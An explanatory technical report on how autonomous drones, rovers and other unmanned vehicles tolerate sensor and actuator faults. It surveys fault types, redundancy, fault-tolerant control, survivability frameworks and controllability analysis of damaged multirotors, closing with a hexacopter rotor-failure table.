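# Survivability and fault tolerance of autonomous unmanned vehicles when sensors or actuators fail

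## What can fail in an unmanned vehicle, and what surviving it means

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, car, boat, submersible or planetary rover with nobody aboard to steer it. An autonomous one also needs no continuous remote steering, because onboard software reads the sensors, works out where the vehicle is and drives the motors. Fault tolerance is the vehicle's ability to keep operating, perhaps less well, after one of its parts malfunctions.

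Crewed aircraft have long relied on the pilot to cope with failures. *Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues, 2010) describes Delta Airlines flight 1080, whose elevator (the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down) jammed at 19 degrees. The pilot had no indication of what had happened but managed to land using the remaining controls. An unmanned vehicle has to handle such failures in software. An operator may be watching from the ground, but Fourlas and Karras (2021), in *A Survey on Fault Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control Methods*, judge that the operator's intervention is usually limited and most likely insufficient or late.

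In this report, a fault is an unwanted change in a component, such as a biased sensor or a weakened motor, and a failure is the complete loss of function in a component or the whole vehicle. The field uses these terms more loosely. Verhaegen and colleagues, for example, call a dead actuator a "total fault". *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025) adds a third term, error, for a wrong estimate of the vehicle's state that a fault causes and that may lead to a failure. Survivability is the ability to keep providing acceptable, possibly reduced, service after faults or damage, though competing frameworks define it differently.

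### One pass round the control loop

A small drone with four rotors, called a quadrotor, usually carries an inertial measurement unit, which combines gyroscopes (for turning rates) with accelerometers, plus a barometer for height, a magnetometer for heading and a satellite navigation receiver. No single sensor gives the drone's full state, meaning its position, velocity and orientation, so software called the estimator combines their readings. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, does this with an extended Kalman filter. The filter predicts the drone's next state from the inertial data, then shifts that prediction toward the other sensors' readings, more strongly for sensors with less assumed noise.

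The controller compares the estimate with the target. In PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, an error in position becomes a desired velocity, an error in velocity becomes a desired acceleration, and the acceleration becomes a total thrust and a tilt. An error in tilt becomes a desired turning rate, and an error in turning rate becomes a torque. Control allocation, also known as mixing, then splits the thrust and torque among the motors. The propellers change speed, the drone moves, the sensors register the movement, and the next pass begins. Parrot's control loop runs 200 times a second, according to *Drone controller*, a page in the French drone maker's developer documentation.

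A fault anywhere in the control loop affects the rest of the loop. Suppose a drone should hover at two metres, has only a barometer to measure height, and the barometer starts to read three metres too high. The controller lowers the drone to bring the reading back to two metres, and the drone hits the ground even though every motor works. Grob and Bresciani, two PX4 maintainers, also describe inertial data as feeding both the estimator and the control loops directly, so errors from a bad gyroscope can reach the motors by two routes.

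### How actuators and sensors go wrong

Actuators are the parts that push: motors with propellers, servos that move control surfaces, steering, brakes, thrusters. Verhaegen and colleagues give a formula that covers most of what can happen to one of them:

actual output = σ × command + (1 − σ) × ū

Here σ is 1 for a healthy actuator, 0 for a failed one, and between 0 and 1 for a partial fault. The term ū is the part of the actuator's output that the controller cannot influence. The main cases differ only in σ and ū.

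- Loss of effectiveness (σ below 1, ū zero): a damaged propeller gives less thrust than the controller expects, the case that Avram, Zhang and Khalili, in *Quadrotor Actuator Fault Diagnosis with Real-Time Experimental Results*, study.
- Stuck (σ zero, ū constant): Rupp (2005), in *Fault-Tolerant Control and Fault Detection for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, gives the example of a rudder stuck at an angle of five degrees.
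- Floating (σ zero, no useful force): a control surface loses its hydraulic fluid and swings freely in the airflow.
- Running at full output (σ zero, ū at its limit): an electronic fault drives a surface against its stop and holds it there.
- Uncommanded output (σ zero, ū changing by itself): an underwater thruster fires in bursts that no command explains.

The value of ū affects how much the other actuators must do. If the failed actuator produces nothing, they only have to take over its share. If it is stuck or at full output, they must also cancel its output. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025) applies an equivalent formula to the valves that drive heavy wheeled robots, and distinguishes a valve stuck at a non-zero signal from one that receives no signal. Neither valve responds to the controller, but the stuck one may keep driving its wheel.

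Complete failures can also be sudden. *Fast Fault Detection on a Quadrotor using Onboard Sensors* (2021) describes tests in which a real quadrotor ejected a propeller in flight. That rotor lost its thrust immediately, with no gradual spin-down, while the motor's speed measurements stayed accurate.

Partial faults sound milder, and often are, but Verhaegen and colleagues show with a small example that half an actuator can be too little. Their system is unstable by itself, like a stick balanced on a finger, and a controller with a proportional gain of 1.5 and an integral gain of 5 keeps it steady. Write k for the fraction of actuator effectiveness that remains. The behaviour of the loop then depends on the roots of

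s² + (1.5k − 1)s + 5k = 0

and disturbances die out only if 1.5k is greater than 1, so the loop needs two thirds of its normal effectiveness. At k = 1 it is stable. After a 50% loss it oscillates, and the swings double in size roughly every five and a half seconds. Nothing has broken completely, and the controller is doing exactly what its designer intended.

Sensor faults have their own standard list.

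- Bias, a constant offset: Bulusu cites an attack in which a single acoustic tone made a drone's gyroscope resonate and give a biased turning rate, which upset the estimate and then the drone.
- Drift, an offset that grows: *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists temperature changes that slowly pull a sensor out of calibration.
- Freeze, a constant reading whatever the true value: the small vane that measures an aircraft's angle to the airflow can stick, as *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) notes.
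- Dropout, no usable reading: a camera that tracks the ground for position loses its features in poor light.
- Plausible but wrong values: a satellite signal bounces off a building and gives a believable position some distance from the true one.

The last item is probably the hardest to deal with, because the reading passes any simple range check. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), in *UAV-SEAD*, collected logs from over 52 hours of real quadrotor flight, across 1,396 flights, without injecting any artificial faults. They conclude that checking each sensor stream separately is often impractical, since a faulty input can look normal while contradicting the true state of the vehicle. In one example, a drone's altitude rises notably while its thrust falls, which is physically contradictory even though each signal looks normal on its own. Their flights were mostly indoors, with satellite positioning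 in only about four and a half of the 52 hours, so the collection covers satellite faults less thoroughly than its size suggests.

Faults also differ in how they develop. Verhaegen and colleagues distinguish abrupt faults, slow faults that come with ageing, and intermittent faults such as those from a half-broken wire. Slow faults do less harm at first and are harder to notice. Changes to the vehicle's own body, including structural damage, form a further class, which Verhaegen and colleagues consider the most difficult because it is so varied. A shifted payload can have a similar effect without any part breaking, because the drone's inertia changes and the controller's gains no longer fit.

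Sensor and actuator faults can be hard to tell apart in flight. A motor with rising electrical resistance draws uneven current, and if the voltage drops far enough, the satellite receiver can restart, so the actuator fault shows up as a sensor dropout. The usual model, which *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) also adopts, includes actuator faults in the equation for the vehicle's motion and sensor faults only in the equation for the measurement. But the controller infers the motion from the measurement. Verhaegen and colleagues point out that a suitable sensor-fault signal can therefore reproduce the effect of an actuator fault on the output.

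### Spare parts, and models that stand in for them

The oldest remedy is hardware redundancy, carrying more than one of a part. With two altimeters, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which reading is wrong. A third lets it take a majority vote and ignore the reading that disagrees. Verhaegen and colleagues add the condition that only one of the three may be faulty. Voting also assumes that the sensors fail independently. Three identical airspeed probes in the same icing cloud may clog together, and the majority reading would then be wrong.

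Analytical redundancy uses a mathematical model instead of a spare part. From the motor commands and recent motion, the software can calculate roughly what a sensor should read, and a persistent gap between the actual and calculated readings (the residual) points to a fault. *Application of fault-tolerant controls to UAVs* (Vos and Motazed, 1996) described an early version for unmanned aircraft. Its filter predicted the aircraft's state from past commands and measurements, and easily detected a gyroscope failure in telemetry recorded during a real flight. The autopilot's recovery by reconfiguring itself took place only in simulation.

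The two methods combine well. Fourlas and Karras report work in which a Kalman filter allowed two inertial units to do what normally takes three, because its model could be used to identify the faulty unit when the two disagreed. Flight experiments supported this result. The model is the weak point. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that model-based methods often perform poorly on small drones because these aircraft react strongly to gusts, payload and propeller wear.

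Large airliners can carry triple sets of hydraulic lines, pumps and actuators, but on a small vehicle every spare part reduces payload and battery life and adds cost. Vos and Motazed called multiply-redundant schemes prohibitively expensive where low cost and small size are critical, and *Actuator Fault Detection in UAVs*, a handbook chapter, likewise says fault tolerance on small, cheap aircraft should add few sensors or actuators. This argument has weakened for some sensors, since inertial units are now cheap chips and PX4 supports three of them on one drone. It mostly still holds for actuators. A quadrotor needs all four rotors to control total thrust and rotation about three axes, so it has no spare, and a design with six or eight has to lift the extra motors on every flight.

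### Passive and active fault-tolerant control

Detecting a fault is of little use unless the vehicle can still fly or drive with it. Fault-tolerant control, which can be passive or active, keeps a vehicle stable and useful despite a fault.

Passive fault-tolerant control uses one fixed scheme that tolerates faults without needing to detect them. In the balancing example above, a designer could double both gains at the outset. The loop would then survive a 50% loss, which would only return the gains to their original values. But the healthy vehicle would always run at twice the gain, which amplifies sensor noise and works the motors harder. Verhaegen and colleagues consider this a serious disadvantage, because the vehicle permanently loses everyday performance to guard against rare faults. They add that passive designs usually cover only a narrow set of faults, often ones with small effects.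 However, passive schemes need little computing and can be more reliable because they have fewer parts that can fail.

*Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (Cai and Lovera, 2025) treats a drop in an actuator's effectiveness as one more uncertainty in the model of a vertical take-off drone. The controller's gains follow a schedule as the drone moves between hovering and winged flight. The design is passive because the gains do not respond to a diagnosis of the fault. In simulation, it tolerated faults better than two standard controllers.

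Active fault-tolerant control first diagnoses the fault and then adjusts the controller to handle it. It may switch to a controller that engineers designed in advance for that fault, or calculate a new one during operation. Calculating a new one can handle more situations but requires the most computation. In the balancing example, an active scheme would keep the normal gains until it detected the loss, then double them.

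Relying on diagnosis creates two new risks. Diagnosis takes time, because a fault's effects must first show up in the measurements, and the swings grow in the meantime. It can also be wrong. Verhaegen and colleagues complain that in much of the literature, diagnosis and control are designed separately, each on the assumption that the other is absent or perfect. They warn that imprecise information between the two can make the vehicle lose stability altogether. It therefore seems fair to ask of any result in the field whether the controller had to find the fault itself or the experimenters supplied that information.

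### Saving the mission, the vehicle or the people nearby

Sometimes no controller can restore normal service, and the vehicle needs graceful degradation, a planned step down to a lesser but still safe level of function. A multirotor's layered controller suits this approach. The outer layer holds position and needs a position estimate, but keeping the drone level requires mainly the inertial unit. A drone that loses satellite and camera positioning can therefore switch off the outer layer, stay upright and descend, drifting with the wind.

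The last step is the minimal risk condition, the stable state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. For a drone this usually means landed, for a car stopped, and for many submersibles floating at the surface. Regulators attach duties to it. How hard it is to reach varies a lot. A car with a dead engine still has brakes and rolls to a halt, although a live motorway lane is a poor place to stop. A multirotor needs working sensors, rotors and battery charge until it reaches the ground, so the fault may have disabled what it needs to land.

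"Surviving" a fault can mean saving the mission, saving the vehicle or protecting people, and these goals can conflict. If a delivery drone loses part of its thrust above a busy street, flying on might still get the parcel delivered. Turning back to the depot gives the best chance of keeping the drone intact, but takes it over more pedestrians. Landing at once on an empty roof is safest for everyone below, but probably wrecks the drone. On a crewed aircraft, saving the vehicle and protecting people mostly coincide, because people are inside it. With nobody aboard, deliberately sacrificing the vehicle becomes a legitimate and even a good outcome.

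Researchers do not give the three equal attention. In *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems*, Zhang, Furqan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 458 papers and counted 380 mentions of reliability and 364 of performance, with safety among the less frequent terms. Their survey covers drone networks and computing and leaves out hardware-level reliability, so it provides little evidence about flight control. Still, a paper that reports a high "survival" rate may well be counting completed missions, which does not measure the risk to people below.

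Different kinds of evidence for fault tolerance support different claims. A proposed framework can organise the problem, but it cannot show that any vehicle survives. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but no others. A reliability calculation gives a probability of loss that is only as accurate as the failure and detection rates used in it. Simulation can test thousands of faults on a model of the vehicle, including faults too dangerous to test in flight. A flight test with a failed part uses the real vehicle, but generally covers only a few faults that the experimenters chose. Service records and accident investigations cover faults that occurred in operation, but they rarely show how often similar vehicles had the same fault and survived.

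## Frameworks proposed for survivability

*Introduction and Background*, a chapter of a textbook on information assurance, states that survivability has no single agreed definition. It starts from the vague notion that a system should tolerate diverse faults. These include component faults, whose behaviour and frequency can be very predictable, and deliberate attacks, which may be totally unpredictable. The frameworks proposed for unmanned vehicles differ in which of these they cover and in whether anyone could test a vehicle against them. Two engineers who watch the same drone return with a weak motor can disagree over whether it survived, unless someone has defined beforehand what counts as surviving that fault and for how long the drone must do so.

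### Survivability as a list of acceptable services

Knight and Sullivan (2000) wrote *On the Definition of Survivability* about the computers behind banking and telecommunications. They objected that the usual measures, such as reliability and availability, do not include degraded service as an explicit requirement. A bank's cash machines may work, for example, while its online transfers are down. Knight and Sullivan therefore defined survivability through a specification that states which forms of degraded service are acceptable, under what circumstances each is most useful, and for what fraction of the time each is acceptable. Knight, Strunk and Sullivan (2003) kept all three parts and had the system's users judge what is acceptable. A graph can represent such a specification, with a node for each acceptable level of service and an arrow for each permitted change of level.

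The definition carries over to vehicles fairly easily. Take an invented drone that inspects power lines, with three levels of service.

- Inspection: the drone follows its route at up to 10 metres per second and films. This level requires four healthy motors and a good position estimate, and must fill at least 95% of flight time.
- Return: the drone stops filming and flies home at no more than 4 metres per second. This is acceptable if a motor has lost up to 20% of its effectiveness or one of two satellite receivers has dropped out, for at most 4.9% of flight time.
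- Landing: the drone stays level and descends at 1 metre per second, drifting with the wind. This is acceptable only without a usable position estimate, for at most 0.1% of flight time.

The drone may switch from inspection to return or landing, and from return to landing. It must not move back up a level in flight, even if the fault seems to clear, because an intermittent fault could then make it switch back and forth between levels.

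A tester can check from flight logs whether a drone met the whole specification. Suppose that in 1,000 flight hours the drone spent 960 hours inspecting, 39.5 hours returning and half an hour landing. These shares are within their limits. But if the drone once kept inspecting for 20 seconds after losing its position estimate, it violated the specification, even if it hit nothing.

The fraction of time is a poor measure for vehicles, though. A bank resumes service after an outage, and the harm depends largely on how long the outage lasts. A drone whose motors all stop at a height of 50 metres hits the ground in about 3.2 seconds, which is less than a millionth of 1,000 hours. A vehicle specification would also need to limit how often the vehicle may drop out of every acceptable level, say to once in 100,000 flight hours. Such a limit is much harder to check. If losses occur at a constant rate,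 supporting it at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 flight hours without a loss.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues also object that Knight's specification contains neither a model of how the system behaves nor a method for verifying that a system meets the specification. They propose a probabilistic model to address this, but it is for networked information systems, and a vehicle would also need a model of its motion.

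### Proving that the step down works

Strunk and Knight then asked how a system could change level reliably. Aviation standards allow about one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Assured Reconfiguration*, Knight and Strunk (2005) argue that this rate is essentially impossible to demonstrate for large software, but that most functions do not need to be that reliable. A function can fail occasionally if it stops cleanly and the aircraft has something simpler to fall back on. As Strunk and Knight (2006) explain in *Dependability through Assured Reconfiguration in Embedded System Software*, the main software then has less demanding requirements, but the reconfiguration itself must work with very high assurance.

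The framework formally defines a correct reconfiguration. It begins when an application raises a signal, and ends when all applications have finished initialising or another signal interrupts them. The new configuration must suit the circumstances, and the change must finish within a time bound. A chosen invariant (a condition that the system must never break) must hold throughout. Another rule restricts the sequences in which signals may arrive.

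Knight and Strunk used PVS, a theorem prover in which a computer checks every step, to prove that any system of a certain abstract type has these properties. PVS needed more than three and a half hours for one of these general proofs, but they do not have to be repeated for each aircraft. The developer of a particular aircraft only describes its applications, configurations and transitions, and PVS generates a list of smaller statements that must be true for the description to fit the abstract type.

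Knight and Strunk use the example of a hypothetical unmanned aircraft with four applications: sensors, flight control, autopilot and pilot interface. Changes in electrical power, the rudder or the autopilot can trigger a reconfiguration. They list eight combinations of these conditions. The best is full service, with the alternator running, the rudder working and a normal autopilot. In the worst, the aircraft runs on battery power with its autopilot disabled, and the flight control software compensates for a rudder jammed hard over to one side.

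Knight and Strunk also trace what happens if the rudder jams to the left during full service. In the first time frame, the sensor application raises the signal while the others run normally. In the second, the applications bring their data into a consistent state in case they have to change. In the third, flight control prepares to adjust for the rudder, and in the fourth, everything runs normally again in the new configuration. PVS generated 75 statements for this aircraft, and all were proved. Most were trivial or came from the particular way PVS was used, and Knight and Strunk warn that larger systems could be harder.

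This guarantee covers only the order and timing of software events. It ensures that the aircraft enters the mode called "adjusting for rudder" on time, but whether an aircraft with a jammed rudder can still fly straight depends on aerodynamics. The guarantee also starts from the signal, so it does not cover faults that the software fails to detect. Finally, it assumes fail-stop computers, which halt when they fail, keep their stored data intact, and never continue with wrong outputs. Sensors often do not fail this way. For example, a stuck airflow vane or a reflected satellite signal keeps producing wrong readings.

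A further difficulty for autonomous vehicles is that they must manage the lowest level of service without a person. Strunk and Knight (2004), in *Assured Reconfiguration of Embedded Real-Time Software*, had earlier applied the method to a NASA system that warns pilots of obstacles on the runway. Its four levels are monitoring the runway and its surroundings, monitoring the runway alone, halting with an alert to the pilots, and commanding a climb with an alert. That system falls back on a person in the cockpit, and the unmanned example seems to rely on a person too, since an aircraft with no autopilot presumably needs somebody at the pilot interface. The simplest arrangement of service levels has only two, a main controller and a backup controller, with a monitor to switch between them. This arrangement has a large literature of its own.

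### Immune systems as a model

Artificial intelligence for unmanned systems has mostly imitated human thought and perception. In *Immune intelligence of unmanned system*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2020) at Beihang University in Beijing propose imitating the immune response as well. The threats they list are attack, disturbance, jamming, blockade, damage, faults and opponents who respond to what the vehicle does. They divide the vehicle's response into perception and diagnosis, adaptation, and learning and evolution.

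Two years later, *Survival intelligence and safety, immunity and green control technologies for unmanned systems* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) made immunity one of three parts of a wider idea, survival intelligence.

- Safety control combines fault-tolerant control with resistance to disturbances such as gusts. The weakened motor, the stuck rudder and the biased gyroscope all belong here.
- Immunity control is for confrontation and competition. The vehicle senses the threat, regulates itself and learns. A forged satellite signal is a natural example.
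- Green control saves energy, time, effort and "burden", which in the group's later work means computation. It is not aimed at any particular fault, though it matters more once a worn motor starts to drain the battery.

These categories overlap. For example, Bulusu cites an acoustic attack on a gyroscope that reaches the control loop as an ordinary sensor bias, so the software may need the same remedy whichever category the problem falls under.

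The comparison with living things goes back to the 1950s, when the cyberneticist Ross Ashby wrote that organisms and control systems share the goal of surviving disturbance. An immune system can respond to germs it has never encountered, whereas many diagnosis schemes search a fixed list of known faults, so the analogy favours detectors that learn what normal operation looks like. Self-tolerance, a keyword of the 2020 paper, may be a more useful idea. An immune system has to leave healthy tissue alone, and causes disease when it doesn't. Similarly, a drone's diagnosis system can mistake a good sensor for a faulty one during a sharp turn and switch it off. False alarms are therefore also a threat to survival, and a study that reports only how many faults it detected does not measure this risk.

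The biological analogy is weaker on response time and repair. The body can take days to respond to a new infection, but a quadrotor that loses a propeller has a fraction of a second. Because propellers cannot regrow as tissue does, "self-healing" on a vehicle can only mean rearranging what is left. Evolution improves a species through the deaths of individuals, a process that does not protect the people beneath a drone that fails. Biology also provides no rule for when a drone should sacrifice itself to protect people, and no figure for how much thrust it may lose or how soon it must recover.

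In *Dynamic closed-loop uncertainty quantification theory with intelligent unmanned systems applications*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) supply some of the mathematics missing from the earlier theory. They criticise the traditional aim of holding the original performance whatever the disturbance, and propose that the vehicle estimate what it can still control and lower its targets to match. Their index of controllability is a weighted sum of three terms. The first covers disturbances with known dynamics, and depends on whether the actuators can oppose them directly and how clearly they show up in the measurements. The second covers disturbances of limited size, and compares the energy of the resulting error with that of the disturbance. The third covers random noise, and measures how much information the output carries about it.

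Several methods in the paper deal directly with failed parts. When an actuator degrades or fails, the decision layer calculates a new safe flight envelope (roughly, the set of motions the drone can still perform safely) and issues only commands that stay inside it. In work on spacecraft, the decision layer trades an actuator's predicted remaining life against performance. The group also uses spare actuators to inject test signals that make faint faults easier to identify. This could help distinguish sensor faults from actuator faults, which sometimes look alike.

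The experiments support parts of the theory. In flight tests, a controller that used air drag to damp a drone's errors, instead of cancelling the drag, kept the drone on its path more accurately than four standard methods. Other experiments showed improved flight safety during deliberate attacks. Neither result is a survival rate after a motor or sensor failure. The theory gives testers more to measure than the biological version did, but Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper still sets no value of the index below which a drone should land.

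### Grading autonomous safety

In *Autonomous safety and security of UAV systems*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2023) criticise scales of autonomy for ranking vehicles by independence and taking safety for granted. They define autonomous safety as a drone's own ability, in a given task and setting, to complete as much of the task as possible while avoiding damage to itself and danger to people or surroundings. It should do this with minimal onboard resources and little or no outside help. They grade this ability in five levels, each with a percentage for its dependence on human intervention and external resources.

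- A1 (100%): a person flies the drone remotely and handles every threat.
- A2 (80%): the drone has a few preset routines for avoidance or protection, which a person starts and stops.
- A3 (50%): an operator identifies the threat, the drone carries out a programmed response, and the operator takes over if that fails.
- A4 (20%): the drone identifies threats and chooses its own response, with limited outside support.
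- A5 (5%): the drone predicts, avoids and counters threats by itself.

The grades are based on an optimisation. For each type of threat, the drone allocates sensing, computing and actuation resources, and each allocation has an expected cost plus a penalty for relying on outside help. The lowest achievable total is called PASS, for "power of autonomous safety and security", and rounding it to a whole number is supposed to give the grade. It is hard to see how this would work as described, because a better result means a lower PASS but a higher grade, and Pan and colleagues give no scale that connects the two.

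The percentages have a similar problem, since they could refer to time, decisions or incidents, and the paper does not specify which. The paper also reproduces an older NASA scale for high-altitude drones, in which the same five figures describe the human share of the work. A tester could choose one meaning, inject a hundred faults and count how often the operator had to step in. But this would measure independence more than safety, because a drone that crashed after every fault without requesting operator help would score very well on the percentages alone.

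The framework proposed by Pan and colleagues also barely mentions component failure. It lists physical threats (obstacles, electronic fences and electromagnetic interference), as well as hacking, spoofing and attacks on the drone's artificial intelligence. A broken rotor or a frozen gyroscope would fit only under its general mention of system anomalies. Pan and colleagues call the framework ideal and theoretical, and they report no experiment with it.

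### Predicting wear and slowing down

In a line of research at the Georgia Institute of Technology, long associated with the engineer George Vachtsevanos, the vehicle diagnoses the fault, estimates the damaged part's remaining useful life (prognosis), and then gives up speed or accuracy to make the part last. *Resilient-based Control Reconfiguration of Autonomous Systems* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2017) borrows a definition of resilience from safety engineering, as the ability of a system to adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance and so sustain the operations it needs.

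Their architecture has three tiers. The lowest handles small faults by adjusting the set-points of single components. The middle tier redistributes control among the actuators, and the highest changes the mission itself, for example by planning a new route. Oh and colleagues work on the middle tier. At each step, their controller predicts a short time ahead and chooses the commands with the lowest total cost. The cost includes the usual terms for distance from the target and control effort, plus a term for the capability that the vehicle uses up. The higher the weight on this last term, the more slowly the vehicle travels and the farther it can get.

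The case study simulates an 11.8-kilogram hovercraft with two fans as it crosses a flat area from one corner to a target 80 metres along and 80 metres across. After 50 seconds, a fault starts in the right-hand fan motor. Its severity rises from 1 (healthy) to 10 (dead), and rises faster when the motor works harder. The motor produces the commanded thrust divided by the severity, so at severity 4 it produces a quarter of the commanded thrust.

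| Condition | Greatest possible distance | Mission time | Right motor fails at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, ordinary controller | 177.61 m | 241 s | – |
| Faulty, ordinary controller | 55.87 m | not completed | 75.5 s |
| Faulty, reconfigured, weight 0 | 103.50 m | not completed | no failure |
| Faulty, reconfigured, weight 100 | 143.41 m | 422 s | 480.5 s |
| Faulty, reconfigured, weight 200 | 194.38 m | 527 s | 482.5 s |

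The ordinary controller tried to hold the craft's heading by demanding more thrust as the motor weakened, which drained the energy supply and wore the motor out faster until it failed. The reconfigured controller instead let the craft turn right until it pointed backwards, then reversed the healthy left fan to swing it round and push it toward the target, and repeated this until it arrived. The craft arrived about a minute before the motor failed when the weight was 100, and about 45 seconds after the failure, on one fan, when the weight was 200.

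Some of the improvement probably has little to do with prognosis. Even at weight zero, the new controller increased the possible distance from 56 to 104 metres, which is more than half of the gain achieved at weight 100. At weight 200, the damaged craft could go further than the healthy one, but only because the healthy craft's controller was not trying to save energy. A fairer comparison would give the healthy craft the same optimising controller.

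In the simulation, Oh and colleagues also assume that the diagnosis, the prognosis and the decision to call in the middle tier are given, although these are the hardest things to get. They leave uncertainty to future work, but a prediction of remaining life that is 30% too long could strand the craft short of its target. Each command took up to 0.16 seconds to compute on a desktop computer. That may be fast enough for a slow hovercraft, which can drift while it waits for a command, but Parrot's drone control loop would run 32 times in the same period. The method also needs a vehicle that remains controllable after the failure. The hovercraft does because one fan can still turn it, and researchers working on resilience to loss of control authority study mathematically when this holds in general.

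Even so, a tester could repeat this experiment on a real vehicle and measure distance, mission time and time to failure. The approach suits gradual wear but not the sudden loss of a propeller, which leaves no remaining life to manage.

### Counting the starting states that stay safe

The most exact definition comes from researchers who were not thinking about vehicles at all. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, consider any system whose state follows fixed equations. The user marks out a desirable region of states, called X⁺. Some starting states in X⁺ lead to motion that stays inside the region for the whole time from 0 to t, and these form the basin of survival. Survivability is the share of the region that the basin fills:

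S(t) = volume of the basin of survival up to time t ÷ volume of X⁺

If a sudden shock moves the system to a random state within the region, S(t) is the probability that the system stays in the region until time t. If a shock can also move the system out of the region immediately, the overall probability of survival is S(t) multiplied by the probability that the shock leaves the system inside the region.

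Ordinary stability analysis examines where a system ends up, while S(t) also depends on the path it takes to get there. Hellmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a penguin on skis that falls over a cliff and slides to the finish on its back. Similarly, a simulated drone may sink five metres after a motor fault and then settle into a steady hover, which counts as stable, but a real drone that started at a height of three metres would have hit the ground.

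S(t) can be calculated for the unstable loop from the balancing example, which has lost half its actuator effectiveness. The desirable region is every error between −1 and 1. The starting error is drawn uniformly from that range, and the controller's running total of past errors starts at zero. A healthy loop never leaves the region, so its S(t) is always 1. In the damaged loop the swings grow, and those that start with larger errors cross the limit first. About 47% of starting states are still inside the region after 7 seconds and about 22% after 13, and eventually almost none are. A stability test would only show that the loop is unstable, while S(t) also shows that a vehicle able to land within 7 seconds has a nearly even chance of staying in the region until it lands.

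Nobody can calculate the volume directly for realistic models, but testers can easily estimate it by simulating random starting states and counting how many survive. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, regardless of how many variables the model has. For linear systems, Hellmann and colleagues also derive a lower bound that needs no simulated trajectories.

The examples used for this survivability measure are the Earth's carbon cycle, a network of neurons and power grids. In the carbon model, some paths pass through a state with almost no vegetation before they recover. An older measure, basin stability, counts these paths as successes, but survivability counts them as failures because civilisation would not have lasted until the recovery.

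When applied to vehicles, S(t) depends heavily on choices that the definition leaves open. A larger region or a narrower spread of starting states raises S(t) without any change to the vehicle. The equations are deterministic, so they would need to be extended to include gusts that arrive during the run. The definition varies the starting state, but a fault changes the equations, so a tester would have to calculate a separate S(t) for every fault.

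### What a tester could check

| Framework | Threats covered | What a tester could measure | Demonstration so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification of degraded services | Any circumstance the designer lists | Time at each level, forbidden transitions | Example for information systems |
| Assured reconfiguration | Faults that raise a signal | Switching time, correct new configuration, invariant | Computer-checked proof for a hypothetical unmanned aircraft |
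| Immune and survival intelligence, with the 2025 theory | Faults, disturbances, attacks, scarce resources | Controllability index, with no pass mark | Experiments on parts of the 2025 theory |
| Autonomous safety grades | Obstacles, interference, hacking, attacks on AI | Dependence on outside help, once somebody defines it | None |
| Resilience through prognosis | Gradual wear of a component | Distance, mission time, time to failure | Simulated hovercraft with one failing motor |
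| Survivability of dynamical systems | Sudden shocks to the system's state | Share of starting states that stay in the region until time t | Simulated carbon cycle, neurons and power grids |

The frameworks that list the most threats tend to have the vaguest criteria. This is understandable, since no single number is likely to cover both a worn bearing and a cyberattack, but it makes these frameworks more useful as checklists for designers than as pass-or-fail standards for vehicles.

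The narrower frameworks could be used together. For the inspection drone, the specification of services already describes the landing level, and an engineer could turn it into a region of states, for instance a tilt below 30 degrees and a descent slower than 2 metres per second. Landing from a height of 40 metres takes 40 seconds, so the relevant figure for each fault is S(40). A proof in the style of Strunk and Knight could then cover the switch into the landing level. The engineer would still need a trustworthy model of the faulty drone. For some faults the basin of survival will be empty whatever the software does, because the remaining rotors cannot produce the forces needed for level flight.

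## Proofs of what a damaged vehicle can still do

Before designing a fault-tolerant controller, engineers can calculate whether the remaining actuators can still produce the forces and torques the vehicle needs. If the actuators cannot, no controller, hand-written or trained, can make them do so.

These proofs establish whether a damaged vehicle is controllable, meaning that its actuators, working within their limits, can steer it from any state to any other in a finite time.

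### Room to push in every direction

*Controllability Analysis for Multirotor Helicopter Rotor Degradation and Failure* (Du, Quan and colleagues, 2014) presents a controllability test for drones with any number of rotors. The model describes a drone near hover with eight numbers: its height, its angles of roll (leaning sideways), pitch (nose up or down) and yaw (heading), and the rates at which these four change. The inputs are the total thrust and the torques about the three axes.

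The usual test for a linear model like this is a rank condition, a calculation that shows whether the inputs can influence all eight numbers, directly or through the vehicle's own motion. But this test is reliable only when every input can act in both directions. A boat on a single tow rope passes it because pulling the rope moves the boat, but the rope can't push the boat back. Ordinary rotors have the same limitation. Each can lift with any force between zero and its maximum but can't pull the drone down.

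Du and colleagues therefore also look at the attainable control set, a four-dimensional solid with flat faces that contains every combination of thrust and torque the working rotors can produce. At the hover point, thrust equals the drone's weight and all three torques are zero. Du and colleagues prove that the drone is controllable if and only if it passes the rank condition and the hover point lies strictly inside the attainable control set. If the point lies on the boundary, the drone can hover in still air, but there is some push it cannot make, so it could not recover from a gust in the opposite direction.

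The available control authority index is the distance from the hover point to the nearest edge of the set of thrusts and torques the rotors can produce. It is negative if the point lies outside the set. A computer takes three rotors at a time and finds the one direction of thrust and torque to which they contribute nothing. It then calculates how far the set extends in that direction with the other rotors at their limits, which gives the distance from the hover point to the edge. The index is the smallest such distance over all groups of three. A drone with six rotors has only 20 groups, so the calculation is quick.

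### A hexacopter with no rotor to spare

Du and colleagues applied the test to a hexacopter, a drone with six rotors at the corners of a hexagon. It weighs 1.535 kg, so the rotors must lift 15.04 newtons, and each can lift up to 6.125 newtons. The standard layout, going round the hexagon, is PNPNPN, where P is a rotor that turns clockwise and N is one that turns anticlockwise. The alternative, PPNNPN, uses the same parts in a different order.

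| Failed rotor | Index, PNPNPN | Index, PPNNPN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4861 | 1.1295 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.7221 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.4510 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 0 |

Passing the rank condition does not by itself show that a damaged vehicle can recover. Every case in the table passes, including the PNPNPN hexacopter, which cannot recover even though it has five rotors left and a quadrotor flies with four.

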